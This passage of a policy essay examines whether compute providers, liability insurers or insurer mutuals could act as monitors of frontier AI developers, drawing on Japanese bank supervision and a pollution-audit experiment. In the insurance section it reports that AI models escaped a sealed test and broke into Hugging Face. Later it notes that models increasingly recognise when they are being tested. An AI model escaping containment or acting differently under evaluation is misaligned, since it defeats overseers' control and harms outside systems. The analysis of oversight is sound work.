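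In November 2026 BIS formally rescinded most of the 2025 framework and closed part of the gap that its 2009 opinion had left. Its stated aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round limits on chip exports (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

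"Significant" means a total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations, above 12 million, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's computing across several sites. Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

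To comply with the rule, operators need to know who ultimately owns a customer and how much computing power it gets, the two things they can see best. They do not have to find out whether a customer's model is safe. The rule also does not apply to their service to OpenAI or Anthropic, which are headquartered in the United States. It suggests that a government can give providers a narrow, measurable duty, but it does not show whether they would judge safety well.

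### Several suppliers, or none

Even a provider with perfect records would know only about the work in its own data centres. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic has three main cloud suppliers (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) and a series of deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Anthropic has also built software that divides its work among their different chips, partly to depend less on any one of them.

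| Developer | Where its computing power comes from | Who can see all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and directly leased data centres | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Amazon and others | OpenAI |
| Google | Its own data centres | Google |
| Meta | Mostly its own data centres, as of 2024 | Meta |
| SpaceX's AI division | SpaceX's data centres | SpaceX |

In every row, the only company with a complete view is the developer or its owner.

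Suppose a developer carries out 4 × 10²⁵ operations with each of three providers. Each provider sees less than half of the 10²⁶ threshold, although the total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ exceeds it. Banks have the same problem with customers who split a large cash deposit into small ones to avoid a report. Providers could compare records, but Egan and Heim point out that competition law may restrict what rivals can tell one another.

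Heim and colleagues think splitting one very large training run across providers would be hard. A new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much computing power as the last. If the threshold sits just above the current generation, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each share below it, and few companies have enough chips. Splitting also slows training.

That works well against a developer trying to hide a single run. Anthropic's arrangement poses a different problem, because a company with several compute providers can train a model with one, test it with another and run it for customers on a third. Each provider may then see an ordinary job, and none can follow the model from training to use.

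Anthropic also plans to rely less on cloud providers. Under its Anthropic Direct programme, it will lease computing power in dedicated data centres, paying $125.2 billion over five years. Partners will find the sites and run the buildings, so someone outside the company could still turn off the power. One possible partner is a data-centre developer majority-owned by the investment firm Apollo, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers*. Such a landlord would probably have less AI expertise than Google or Amazon. Anthropic, like the main banks' strongest clients, has the means to move away from a well-informed monitor.

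A developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to in-house computing, but they recognise that a company has little reason to report itself. They see a similar danger when provider and developer are close partners, because both gain from rapid progress and so have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. Their suggested remedies include whistleblower schemes, direct inspections and limits on such partnerships.

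### Cutting off a customer

Cloud companies have cut off customers before. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some storage and AI services for an Israeli military unit, after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Encouragingly, Microsoft said it had acted on its own business records without reading the customer's data. But the warning came from journalists. Neither customer was a frontier AI developer or likely to have provided much of its supplier's revenue.

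SpaceX would have far more to lose. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that a single unnamed customer provided 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about $5 billion, and that Bloomberg had identified the customer as Anthropic. A provider in that position is at least as dependent on the relationship as its customer is.

The contracts may also make the threat too slow. After the initial periods end in January and March 2027, either SpaceX or Anthropic can end their agreements on 90 days' notice. The training run in the earlier example took 90 days, so it could finish before the notice period ended. A right to suspend service immediately over a safety concern would be much more useful.

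If a cloud company cited a concern and cut Anthropic off, Anthropic might suspect a pretext, as it would if Google used its position as an investor to halt Anthropic's work. The cloud company would have an additional motive, because cutting Anthropic off would free scarce chips for its own models. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may put their own need for computing power first.

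### What a halt would cost the provider

*SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) puts the rent for that data centre at $1.25 billion a month. If SpaceX suspended the service for three months over a safety concern and found no other tenant, it would lose $3.75 billion in rent. The data centre would keep its value, so SpaceX would have nothing to write down.

Suppose also that a disaster at Anthropic would end the contract for good. With 36 months left, SpaceX would lose $45 billion in rent. If it considered only this money, it would suspend the service only if

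p × $45 billion > $3.75 billion

or if the chance of disaster (p) was above 8.3 per cent. The rent cancels out, just as the size of an investor's stake did, because the threshold is simply 3 months divided by 36. Doubling the rent would change nothing, but the threshold rises as the contract approaches its end:

| Months left on the contract | Chance of disaster above which a three-month halt pays |
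|---|---|
| 36 | 8.3 per cent |
| 12 | 25 per cent |
| 6 | 50 per cent |
| 3 | Never |

These months are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out lawsuits and damage to SpaceX's reputation. Including them would lower the threshold. The calculation also assumes that Anthropic would come back after the halt. If Anthropic instead moved its work elsewhere for good, the halt would cost SpaceX as much as the disaster, and on these figures a halt would never be worthwhile.

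A provider that could quickly find another customer would lose little from a halt. But it would also lose little if the developer failed, so it would have little financial reason to watch the developer. The shortage of chips may put the large cloud companies in this position.

Smaller providers may have the opposite problem. Cape Fear Advisors quote Anthropic's warning that some of its suppliers depend on outside financing to buy chips and build capacity. If such a supplier cut off its largest customer, it might be unable to repay its own lenders. Like a Japanese bank close to its minimum capital requirement, it would have a strong reason to keep the customer going, regardless of what it knew about the customer.

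### Reporting without judging

Supporters can reply that a provider could send its records to the government and let officials decide whether a developer is dangerous. If a developer used several providers, the government could add up their figures without asking competitors to share information with each other. A provider that halted a customer on official orders would also be less open to the suspicion that it wanted the chips for itself.

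Fixed reports would also leave less room for collusion. An inspector can check chip-hours against invoices and electricity bills, unlike a banker's impressions. The provider would still lose money if its report led to a halt, so it would need to face a penalty for false or missing reports. Egan and Heim describe how American banks largely ignored their duty to report large cash transactions from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. The number of reports then rose sharply.

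To protect customers' privacy, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers might report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That would save the government from collecting a lot of confidential data, but it would again leave the provider to decide which customers are suspicious, and the provider has a financial reason to overlook violations. A duty to report every customer above a threshold would be more intrusive but much harder to evade.

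A provider that only passed on its records would no longer be a delegated monitor in the sense that a main bank was, because the government would do the monitoring. Officials would know which developers were using the most computing power and roughly what for, but they would still need access to the developers to learn how the models behaved. Officials might also have their own reasons to be lenient, as Japan's Ministry of Finance did, especially if they had promised voters that AI would bring growth.

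## Insurers as overseers of AI developers

A liability insurer pays when its client is legally responsible for harming someone else, whereas investors and compute providers lose money mainly when a developer fails or stops work. This brings the insurer's interests closer to the public's, but only up to the limit of its cover and only for harm for which the developer is legally liable. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, warn that insurance probably won't make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause unless liability law does.

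### How insurance can reduce harm

An insurer can make clients more careful by charging safer clients less, having each client pay the first part of any loss, requiring safety measures as a condition of cover, inspecting premises, or refusing to insure a client at all. In one study of American drivers, those who let their insurer monitor their driving in the hope of a discount became 30 per cent safer.

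Insurers also pay for safety research. A homeowner who fireproofs a house gets nothing for protecting the neighbours, but an insurer that covers the whole street saves money whenever a fire doesn't spread. American car insurers likewise developed crash tests and lobbied for compulsory airbags.

These examples come from *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) and *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), the fullest case for insurers as overseers of AI. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance against AI failures and could profit if governments took this advice. Trout says that the research was finished before the job began and that AIUC did not fund it.

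### How cover can increase harm

Insurance can also make a client careless, which economists call moral hazard. A fully insured firm whose premium stays the same whether or not it takes precautions saves nothing by taking them, so it has little reason to pay for them.

An insurer can also reduce claims without reducing harm. Trout reports that after some cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by the insurer have stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, because the findings might prove negligence in court. The client is then less likely to be sued successfully, but also less likely to fix the problem. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach by searching old records, and an insurer worried about lawsuits might advise a developer against such searches.

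### What an inspection is worth

Suppose an AI system has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and an inspection would halve that chance. The inspection is worth 0.005 × $100 billion = $500 million to society. An insurer whose cover stops at $1 billion would save only 0.005 × $1 billion = $5 million in expected claims.

| Limit of cover | Expected claims without the inspection | Value of the inspection to the insurer | Share of its value to society |
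|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $3 million | $1.5 million | 0.3 per cent |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $5 million | 1 per cent |
| $2 billion | $20 million | $10 million | 2 per cent |
| $20 billion | $200 million | $100 million | 20 per cent |

This doesn't rule out the idea, because inspections can be cheap. Ten million dollars would pay twenty specialists $500,000 each. Safety measures that cost the developer a lot are harder for an insurer to encourage. If delaying a model cost $200 million and halved the risk, society would gain $300 million overall, but an insurer with $2 billion of cover would save only $10 million in claims. It could not afford a discount large enough to persuade the developer to wait, so it would have to make the delay a condition of cover.

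Refusing cover altogether is a harder decision. An insurer that charges $80 million for $1 billion of cover loses the premium by refusing, so it gains only if the chance of a full claim is above 8 per cent. This threshold is the premium divided by the limit, so the size of the policy cancels out, as the size of an investor's stake did. An insurer can raise its price as the danger grows. But at a 5 per cent chance of disaster, a premium that just covered the expected claims would be $50 million, while the expected harm to society would be $5 billion.

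### Bankruptcy and bailouts

The calculation so far leaves out what the developer would pay. If it expected to pay the other $99 billion, it would have a strong reason to arrange the inspection itself. A judgment-proof developer would not, because it could not pay for all the harm it caused. If victims could recover only $30 billion from it, it would value the inspection at $150 million instead of $500 million.

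Compulsory insurance can partly correct this by turning a distant loss into a premium due every year. It has to be compulsory because a company gains little by insuring against claims it could never pay.

Other researchers had treated judgment-proofness, the inability to pay damages in full, as the main reason to make AI developers buy insurance, and Trout had once agreed. But Trout later estimated that a single company could buy at most about $20 billion of cover, and judged that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could easily pay that much themselves, so only the start-ups looked vulnerable. Anthropic has since raised far more than $20 billion, which further weakens this argument for compulsory insurance against a loss of that size. A $100 billion claim would be harder for Anthropic to pay, because suppliers owed money under its computing contracts might compete with the victims for its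 assets.

No realistic insurance policy would cover the worst cases. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* considers an AI system that kills a million people. Even at $1 million per death, which is low by the standards of American courts, the damages would be $1 trillion. By Trout's figures, that is nearly all the spare capital of American property and liability insurers.

A developer may also expect the government to rescue it. If it owed $100 billion but thought taxpayers would cover $60 billion, it would value the inspection at $200 million. The government could also help through emergency services, cheap loans or contracts. Trout thinks governments increasingly see AI as vital to the economy and national security, which makes a rescue more likely. But he notes that a disaster could instead turn the public and regulators against the industry.

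### Trout's case for a single insurer

Trout first considers why a developer might be careless even without insurance. Companies racing for market share may neglect rare dangers. Each company pays for its own safety research, but rivals can copy the results. An accident at one company could ruin the reputation of all of them. Founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident.

Customers notice when a product is unreliable, so competition already pushes developers to fix many everyday faults. Trout therefore expects insurance to help most with rare, very large accidents that harm people other than customers. Existing policies usually exclude the causes of such accidents, including acts of war, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

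Trout finds that insurers try harder to prevent losses when a few large clients hold big policies, and that specialised insurers control losses better than general ones. Competition can discourage safety work, because after one insurer has paid to make a client safer, a rival can offer that client a lower price. Mutuals, which are insurers owned by their policyholders, have the best record, since their owners benefit directly from fewer losses.

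Trout compares two possible laws:

| | The law Trout warns against | The law Trout prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and users of AI | The few developers at the frontier |
| Against what | A wide range of harms, with exclusions allowed | Named catastrophic risks, with no exclusions for common causes |
| Cover per policy | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who may sell it | Almost any insurer, including one the developer owns | Only highly rated insurers, and none that a single developer owns to insure itself |

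Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic cover for an annual premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit, but that cover much above $500 million would probably be unavailable. Someone would therefore have to create a new insurer. Trout proposes encouraging the developers to form a mutual, and threatening to make insurance companies form a joint underwriting association, a pool in which they share the risk, if the developers do not. Either would probably be the only seller.

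Trout's proposal for mandatory insurance is the closest existing one to a single relationship-based monitor for AI. The insurer would deal with the same few companies for years and employ its own experts. Because the law would require cover, the insurer could stop a developer by refusing to insure it. A main bank's client could turn to the bond market instead, but a developer would have no legal alternative to insurance.

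Trout does not try to measure how much harm a monopoly insurer would prevent. In negligence cases, courts usually judge a company by the standards of its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry could avoid claims by keeping those standards low. To address this, Trout proposes making developers liable for certain catastrophes whether or not they were careless.

### What happened with cyber insurance

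In 2012 the American government hoped that cyber insurers would make companies more secure, much as fire insurers had promoted sprinklers. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that cyber insurance mostly failed to do this and that AI insurance would fail for similar reasons.

Cyber insurers lacked data because companies hid many cyberattacks, and the data they did have soon went out of date because attackers changed their methods so quickly. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) say that insurers doubled or tripled many premiums in response (*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*).

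Insurers also struggled to tell careful clients from careless ones. They relied on questionnaires, but a company that honestly reported requiring a second login step might have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Closer inspection cost money and annoyed clients, who could choose a less demanding insurer. Insurers therefore based most premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so better security brought little or no discount. AI systems are at least as hard to inspect, and experts agree less about what makes them safe.

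Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan clients' systems continuously and generally require certain protections, including a second login step. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' nervousness with helping to make that step standard. Testing AI systems by deliberately attacking them is also fairly cheap, and nobody could test a working nuclear reactor that way. A single insurer under Trout's law would also not lose clients to a less demanding rival.

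Trout thinks even crude premiums could help, because a developer that used its models more widely would pay more. That would discourage excessive use but not carelessness. Suppose two developers of the same size each pay $100 million, and one is twice as likely to cause a disaster. The premium might slow both down, but the more dangerous developer would not lower its premium by becoming safer.

Schwarcz and Wolff have the stronger evidence about ordinary competitive insurance, but they don't show that a specialised monopoly would fail in the same way. Such a monopoly would still face poor data and fast-changing technology. They want governments to require audits, tests and incident reports instead of relying on insurers. Trout also supports more disclosure, so the dispute is mainly about how much insurers could add.

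### The nuclear precedent

Trout finds a more encouraging example in nuclear power. In the 1950s American utilities would not build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers would not provide it alone. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry insurance, made clear who was liable, capped that liability and committed the government to covering losses too large for private insurance. Insurers pooled their money in what became American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), which sends engineers to inspect reactors and charges higher premiums for those that do badly.

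According to Trout, ANI's ratings tend to agree with the government nuclear regulator's. A 1981 study found that ANI's premiums implied one serious accident every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report had estimated one every 20,000 years. Later experience was closer to ANI's figure. This is good evidence that insurers can price a rare danger. However, premiums usually include a margin for uncertainty, so a cautious insurer would have come closer than the government report simply by charging a lot.

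Coverage from American Nuclear Insurers did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. A 1975 change to the law already required every operator to contribute after a major accident at any plant, yet operators set up effective joint oversight only after the meltdown. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, and a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). An operator must belong to INPO to buy insurance from NEIL, and INPO's inspections influence the operator's premiums.

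Trout reports that serious incidents fell by more than 90 per cent and gives insurers much of the credit. But the nuclear industry also had a strong public regulator that could revoke licences, and even INPO, a respected industry body, relied on the government's power. It once got two senior executives removed by passing damaging information to the regulator.

The mutual's role also differs from the one Trout proposes for AI. NEIL mainly insures operators against damage to their own plants and the cost of shutdowns, while ANI covers harm to the public. NEIL's members therefore want to prevent accidents partly because they would suffer the losses themselves. The example is weaker evidence about whether a mutual would work as hard to protect the public.

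The liability cap also limits how far the precedent applies. It made insurance possible, but the operator and its insurer pay nothing for harm above the cap. Although insurers have gained experience since 1957, the maximum private cover that ANI offers, adjusted for inflation, has hardly increased.

### The market in 2026

Many insurers have been withdrawing from covering AI risks. Since 1 January 2026, American insurers have been able to add a template exclusion for generative AI to general liability policies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions that year, and cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of the requests made by subsidiaries of large insurers. One proposed exclusion, from W.R. Berkley, would apply to any claim involving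 "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Insurers don't always use an exclusion once it is approved, and AIG said it had no current plans to use its own.

OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in late 2025, according to the Financial Times. That is less than a third of the cover in the worked example. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. A captive may save its owner money, but it gives no outsider a reason to check on the company.

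A few specialists have entered the market, mostly to insure smaller risks. AIUC sells up to $50 million of cover per client, and Armilla up to $25 million. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a product that pays out if an AI system performs worse than an agreed standard.

In the most detailed map of what insurers offer, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compare 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. That gives 1,430 combinations:

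| Insurers' public position | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Say they cover the threat | 243 | 17.0 per cent |
| Neither clearly cover nor exclude it | 127 | 8.9 per cent |
| Exclude it | 91 | 6.4 per cent |
| No position, or not relevant | 969 | 67.8 per cent |

The figure of 243 is probably too high, because Leung and colleagues relied largely on marketing material rather than signed policies. Insurers also don't concentrate on the most common problems. Seven products cover a model whose accuracy declines over time, although the incident records that Leung and colleagues cite include no such case. Only three cover fraud with faked voices or video, the most frequent recent threat.

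It is unclear whether existing insurance policies cover AI agents acting on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. CSIS reports that security managers later advised companies to check how their policies define a "user", because a definition limited to employees and contractors might exclude such agents.

Insurers also lack access to some of the most capable systems. CSIS cites a June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that restricted releases and outdated tests left insurers unable to evaluate frontier models, so they had to "price uncertainty rather than risk". Selling a developer a policy therefore doesn't by itself give an insurer the inside knowledge that a main bank had. To get that knowledge, the insurer would have to make access a condition of cover.

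### Losses that arrive together

Many businesses depend on the same few AI models. Suppose an insurer sells $10 million of cover to each of 1,000 such businesses, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a full claim in a given year. If their losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, costing $100 million. If all the claims come from a fault in one shared model, the average cost is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. Diversifying across many customers then does not protect the insurer as it protects Diamond's bank.

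Leung and colleagues consider this the only new problem that AI poses for insurers, and found no product that covers such losses across many clients. They discuss several ways to share the losses. With a catastrophe bond, investors put up money in advance and earn interest, but lose some or all of the money if a specified event occurs. A hurricane bond can use wind speed as the trigger, but AI has no accepted equivalent. A model could be offline for a day and cause few claims, or give subtly wrong advice for months and cause thousands, so a bond triggered by outages might pay out in the first case but not the second.

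A government backstop would have more money behind it. CSIS wants Congress to prepare one, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, for losses too large for private insurers, but to introduce it in stages. It also points out that the Act covered about a hundred nuclear reactors at known sites, whereas businesses have built AI into millions of processes. This objection applies less to Trout's mutual, which would insure only a few developers.

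A government backstop could weaken insurers' oversight if it began covering losses at too low a threshold, much as the Japanese government's implicit guarantee weakened oversight by the banks. If the government paid for all losses above $1 billion, an insurer with $20 billion of cover would value the inspection at $5 million instead of $100 million. Leung and colleagues rate the risk of carelessness higher for a backstop than for any of the alternatives, and would require insurers and their clients to bear part of each loss.

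### Would a mutual repeat the main banks' failures?

A mutual would lack a main bank's chief motive for evergreening, because it would have no old loan to the developer that it might have to write down, and it could reconsider its cover at each renewal. But once it learned of an accident, it would have to set money aside for claims, which would give it some reason to delay the investigation.

A mutual's owners would also be the companies it inspected. Suppose four developers own a mutual equally, each has $2 billion of cover and the 1 per cent risk from the earlier example, and the law limits their liability to that cover. The mutual could require all four to adopt the safety measure that costs each developer $200 million and halves the risk. Its expected claims would fall by $40 million, or $10 million per member, so members who looked only at claims would vote against the measure.

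The developers' shared reputation could change the vote. Suppose each of the four companies is worth $1 trillion, and a disaster at any of them would take 2 per cent, or $20 billion, off the value of all four. A developer that adopted the measure alone would save $110 million on average, including the lower claims, which would be too little to justify the measure. If all four adopted it, the combined chance of a disaster would fall from about 4 to 2 per cent, and each would save about $410 million. That would give them good reason to impose the measure on one another. This is the best argument for a mutual, although an accident at one developer might instead send its customers to the others.

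Concern for reputation also gives the members a reason to hide accidents. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging facts about both began to come out. Trout reports that other nuclear operators pressed them to settle, to avoid further harm to the industry's image. A mutual of AI developers might have handled the Medicare breach similarly, advising its members on how to prevent another one while disclosing as little as possible to the public. That would be collusion at the public's expense, even if it made the systems safer.

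Trout argues that a mutual would be independent enough because no single policyholder would control its board. That protects it from one reckless member, but not from all of them acting together. Members might also go easy on a rival in the hope of lenient treatment later. Trout suggests that developers could lend engineers to the mutual, which would bring in scarce expertise. But those engineers would be inspecting companies where they might later want to work.

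Refusing to insure a member would be especially awkward, because the law would then force that member to stop work while its competitors carried on. The member would probably allege a boycott, and although American competition law exempts insurers from many of its rules, the exemption does not cover boycotts. The other members might prefer to keep insuring a dangerous developer on stricter terms.

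The mutual's money would also be vulnerable. At 8 per cent of the limit, the four members would pay $640 million a year in premiums, so one full claim would use up about three years of premiums. The mutual might then have to ask its members for more money just as investors were losing confidence in AI. Japanese banks and life insurers that supplied each other's capital had a similar weakness.

A joint underwriting association would avoid some of these conflicts because its owners would be insurers, not the developers it inspected. Trout ranks it second, expecting higher premiums, less safety research and a more adversarial relationship. The main banks' experience with clients they were close to suggests that a more adversarial relationship might be worth the higher premiums.

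## Changes that could make a monitor trustworthy

For about ten years, Japan's banks largely decided which of their own loans were bad. From late 2001 government inspectors took over part of that decision, and by 2005 the big banks had disposed of most of their bad loans. This clean-up is the best evidence on how outsiders can make a monitor admit what it knows. But the main banks had other weaknesses. They wanted to keep their clients' business, other lenders often left the monitoring to them, and they had no rule for when to act against a client.

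### Inspecting the monitor's own books

The retailer Mycal went bankrupt in September 2001. *The Effort to Stabilise the Financial System in Japan* (Matsubayashi, 2015) reports that its lenders had classed it as a company with "some concerns for the future" but little chance of becoming insolvent. The next month the Financial Services Agency (FSA), the bank supervisor, began special inspections. Its inspectors picked large borrowers whose share prices or credit ratings had changed sharply and checked how their lenders, mostly their main banks, had graded the loans. They did so again in early 2003.

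| | October 2001 to April 2002 | January to April 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Major banks inspected | 13 | 11 |
| Borrowers reviewed | 149, owing ¥12.9 trillion | 167, owing ¥14.4 trillion |
| Borrowers downgraded | 71, owing ¥7.5 trillion | 27, owing ¥2.4 trillion |

The first-round figures come from the Financial Services Agency's *Results of the Special Inspections on Major Banks* (2002). For the second round, the agency's *Results of the Special Inspections and Other Measures* (2003) lists the borrowers reviewed, and The Japan Times' *Costs for bad loans climb 1.3 trillion yen* (2003) reports the downgrades.

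In the first round, the inspectors downgraded nearly half of the borrowers. Some may have deteriorated in the six months since the banks had graded them. All were firms that investors already doubted, so the banks' other loans were probably in better shape. But the count leaves out borrowers that avoided a downgrade by producing a rehabilitation plan. In the second round, the share fell to 16 per cent. The banks may have become more honest, but the inspectors had also examined 142 of the 167 borrowers before.

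Inspections alone did not settle the matter. On the day after the first round ended, the minister in charge said that the banks' capital was sufficient and that they did not need public money, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by the Minister for Financial Services* (2002). The prime minister, Junichiro Koizumi, replaced that minister in the autumn with Heizo Takenaka. In October the Financial Services Agency's *Program for Financial Revival* (2002) set a target of roughly halving the major banks' bad-loan ratio by March 2005. Hoshi and Kashyap (2011), in *Appendix for Why Did Japan Stop Growing?*, describe the main measures, most of which closed off a particular way of hiding losses:

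| What a bank could do before | What the FSA did about it |
|---|---|
| Call a loan sound because the firm was still making payments | Had examiners value the largest loans by the payments they expected in future |
| Grade a borrower more kindly than other banks did | Imposed a single grade on all the major banks |
| Disregard the inspectors' view | Published the total gap between the banks' grades and its own, and ordered banks to narrow it |
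| Miss the targets in its recovery plan | Penalised banks that missed by more than 30 per cent, which cost some senior managers their jobs |
| Count doubtful future tax savings as capital | Made inspectors and auditors stricter about them |

Valuing loans by their expected future payments made a large difference when interest rates were so low that almost any firm could keep up with its interest. Suppose a firm owes ¥100 million and its bank has cut the interest rate to 1 per cent. The inspectors expect five more annual payments of ¥1 million and then ¥40 million from selling the firm's assets. Discounted at the loan's original rate of 3 per cent, those payments are worth about ¥39 million today, so the bank should set aside ¥61 million. Matsubayashi reports that major banks had set aside about 20 per cent before the new method, which raised this by 20 to 30 percentage points.

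The government also offered capital to banks that could no longer hide a shortage. It put ¥1.96 trillion into Resona Bank in 2003, and a later audit found that losses over the next few months had used up all of it. Share prices nevertheless began to recover soon after the rescue, and many observers at the time partly credited the rescue for this.

The major banks' bad-loan ratio fell from 8.4 per cent in March 2002 to 2.9 per cent in March 2005, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Statement by the Minister for Financial Services* (2005). Hoshi and Kashyap's yen figures show a proportionally smaller fall over the same period, from ¥27.6 trillion to ¥13.6 trillion. Both can be right only if the banks' total lending grew by about 40 per cent, which seems unlikely, so the ¥13.6 trillion figure may belong to an earlier year.

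The FSA had help from the economy, as exports were growing strongly at the time. Fukuda and Nakamura found that zombie firms were more likely to recover if they cut staff and sold assets, but that these steps worked less well without transparent accounts, debt relief from lenders and a favourable economy. Hoshi and Kashyap say that the plan worked, and the rating agency Fitch also credited strict inspections and the banks' own efforts to get rid of bad loans (Investment Executive's *Fitch applauds Japanese banks turnaround*). The inspections probably explain why the losses came into the open, while growth and debt relief better explain why so many borrowers survived.

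The FSA's inspectors could catch lenient banks because each bank had already graded every borrower. An investor or compute provider that monitors an AI developer has no such record. A law could require the monitor to record a dated judgement of each serious risk, along with the evidence for it. An inspector could then compare that judgement with the developer's logs, and later with what went wrong. The FSA also used share prices to decide where to look, which would work less well for AI because a developer's shares can rise while its systems become more dangerous.

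### Letting someone else choose and pay

Inspectors can correct a monitor that depends on its client, but removing that dependence might make the monitor more honest. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested this on auditors of industrial pollution.

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with high pollution potential had needed a yearly environmental audit. The state regulator recertified auditors every two years, no auditor could check the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so evidently many auditors were not taking all the measurements.

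Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a reformed system for two years:

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
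| Checks on the auditor | Very few | A second team repeated a random 20 per cent of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Under the ordinary system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29 per cent of audits. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

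About six months after the last audits, the reformed plants also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them, including cutting off their water and electricity.

This is unusually strong evidence that the way an auditor is hired matters more than certification, though Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes. In terms of Tirole's condition for honest reporting, the reform made silence less valuable and accuracy more valuable. Duflo and colleagues expect the changes to work best together. For instance, an auditor who was paid a higher fee but not checked could still take a bribe.

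Parts of the reform would transfer easily to AI. Developers could pay into a common fund that hired their evaluators, and a second team could rerun a sample of tests or search the same logs again. Keeping the checks unexpected would also matter, because a plant that knew the date of an audit could turn on its pollution controls for the day, and AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

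Random assignment would be harder because only a few organisations can assess a frontier model, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Random assignment would also defeat much of the purpose of a relationship-based monitor. The Gujarat auditors needed about three days a year at each plant to take standard measurements, but a monitor that relies on years of contact cannot change clients often. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the same monitor for several years but have someone other than the developer choose and pay it.

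### Several monitors instead of one

Suppose a developer's system has a serious fault, and any monitor that knows about it has a 30 per cent chance of keeping quiet. The chance that nobody speaks up depends on whether the monitors have separate reasons for silence:

| Number of monitors | Separate reasons | Partly shared reasons | Identical reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 per cent | 30 per cent | 30 per cent |
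| 2 | 9 per cent | 21.3 per cent | 30 per cent |
| 3 | 2.7 per cent | 20.2 per cent | 30 per cent |
| 5 | 0.2 per cent | 20.0 per cent | 30 per cent |

The third column assumes a 20 per cent chance that something silences all the monitors at once, such as a fall in AI shares that none of them wants to make worse. Otherwise, each decides separately and has a 12.5 per cent chance of keeping quiet. These numbers are invented, but they show that when monitors share a reason for silence, adding more monitors soon helps very little.

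The extra monitors also cost money. Suppose each costs $20 million a year, and one fault a year would do $1 billion of harm if nobody reported it. If the monitors have separate reasons for staying silent, the third prevents $63 million of harm a year on average and is worth hiring. If they share some of those reasons, it prevents only about $11 million, which is less than it costs.

In this example, free-riding is a smaller problem than it looks. If three monitors each relied on the others and became less careful, they would still do better than one careful monitor unless each missed or hid the fault more than 67 per cent of the time. Shared incentives are a much bigger problem. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all own shares in Anthropic and sell it computing power, so using all three as monitors would provide less independence than using three without shared interests. Caballero and colleagues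 note that weak firms in Japan got the least support from banks that had no group tie to them.

Several monitors would also help an inspector. The FSA could see which bank was being lenient because other banks had graded the same borrower.

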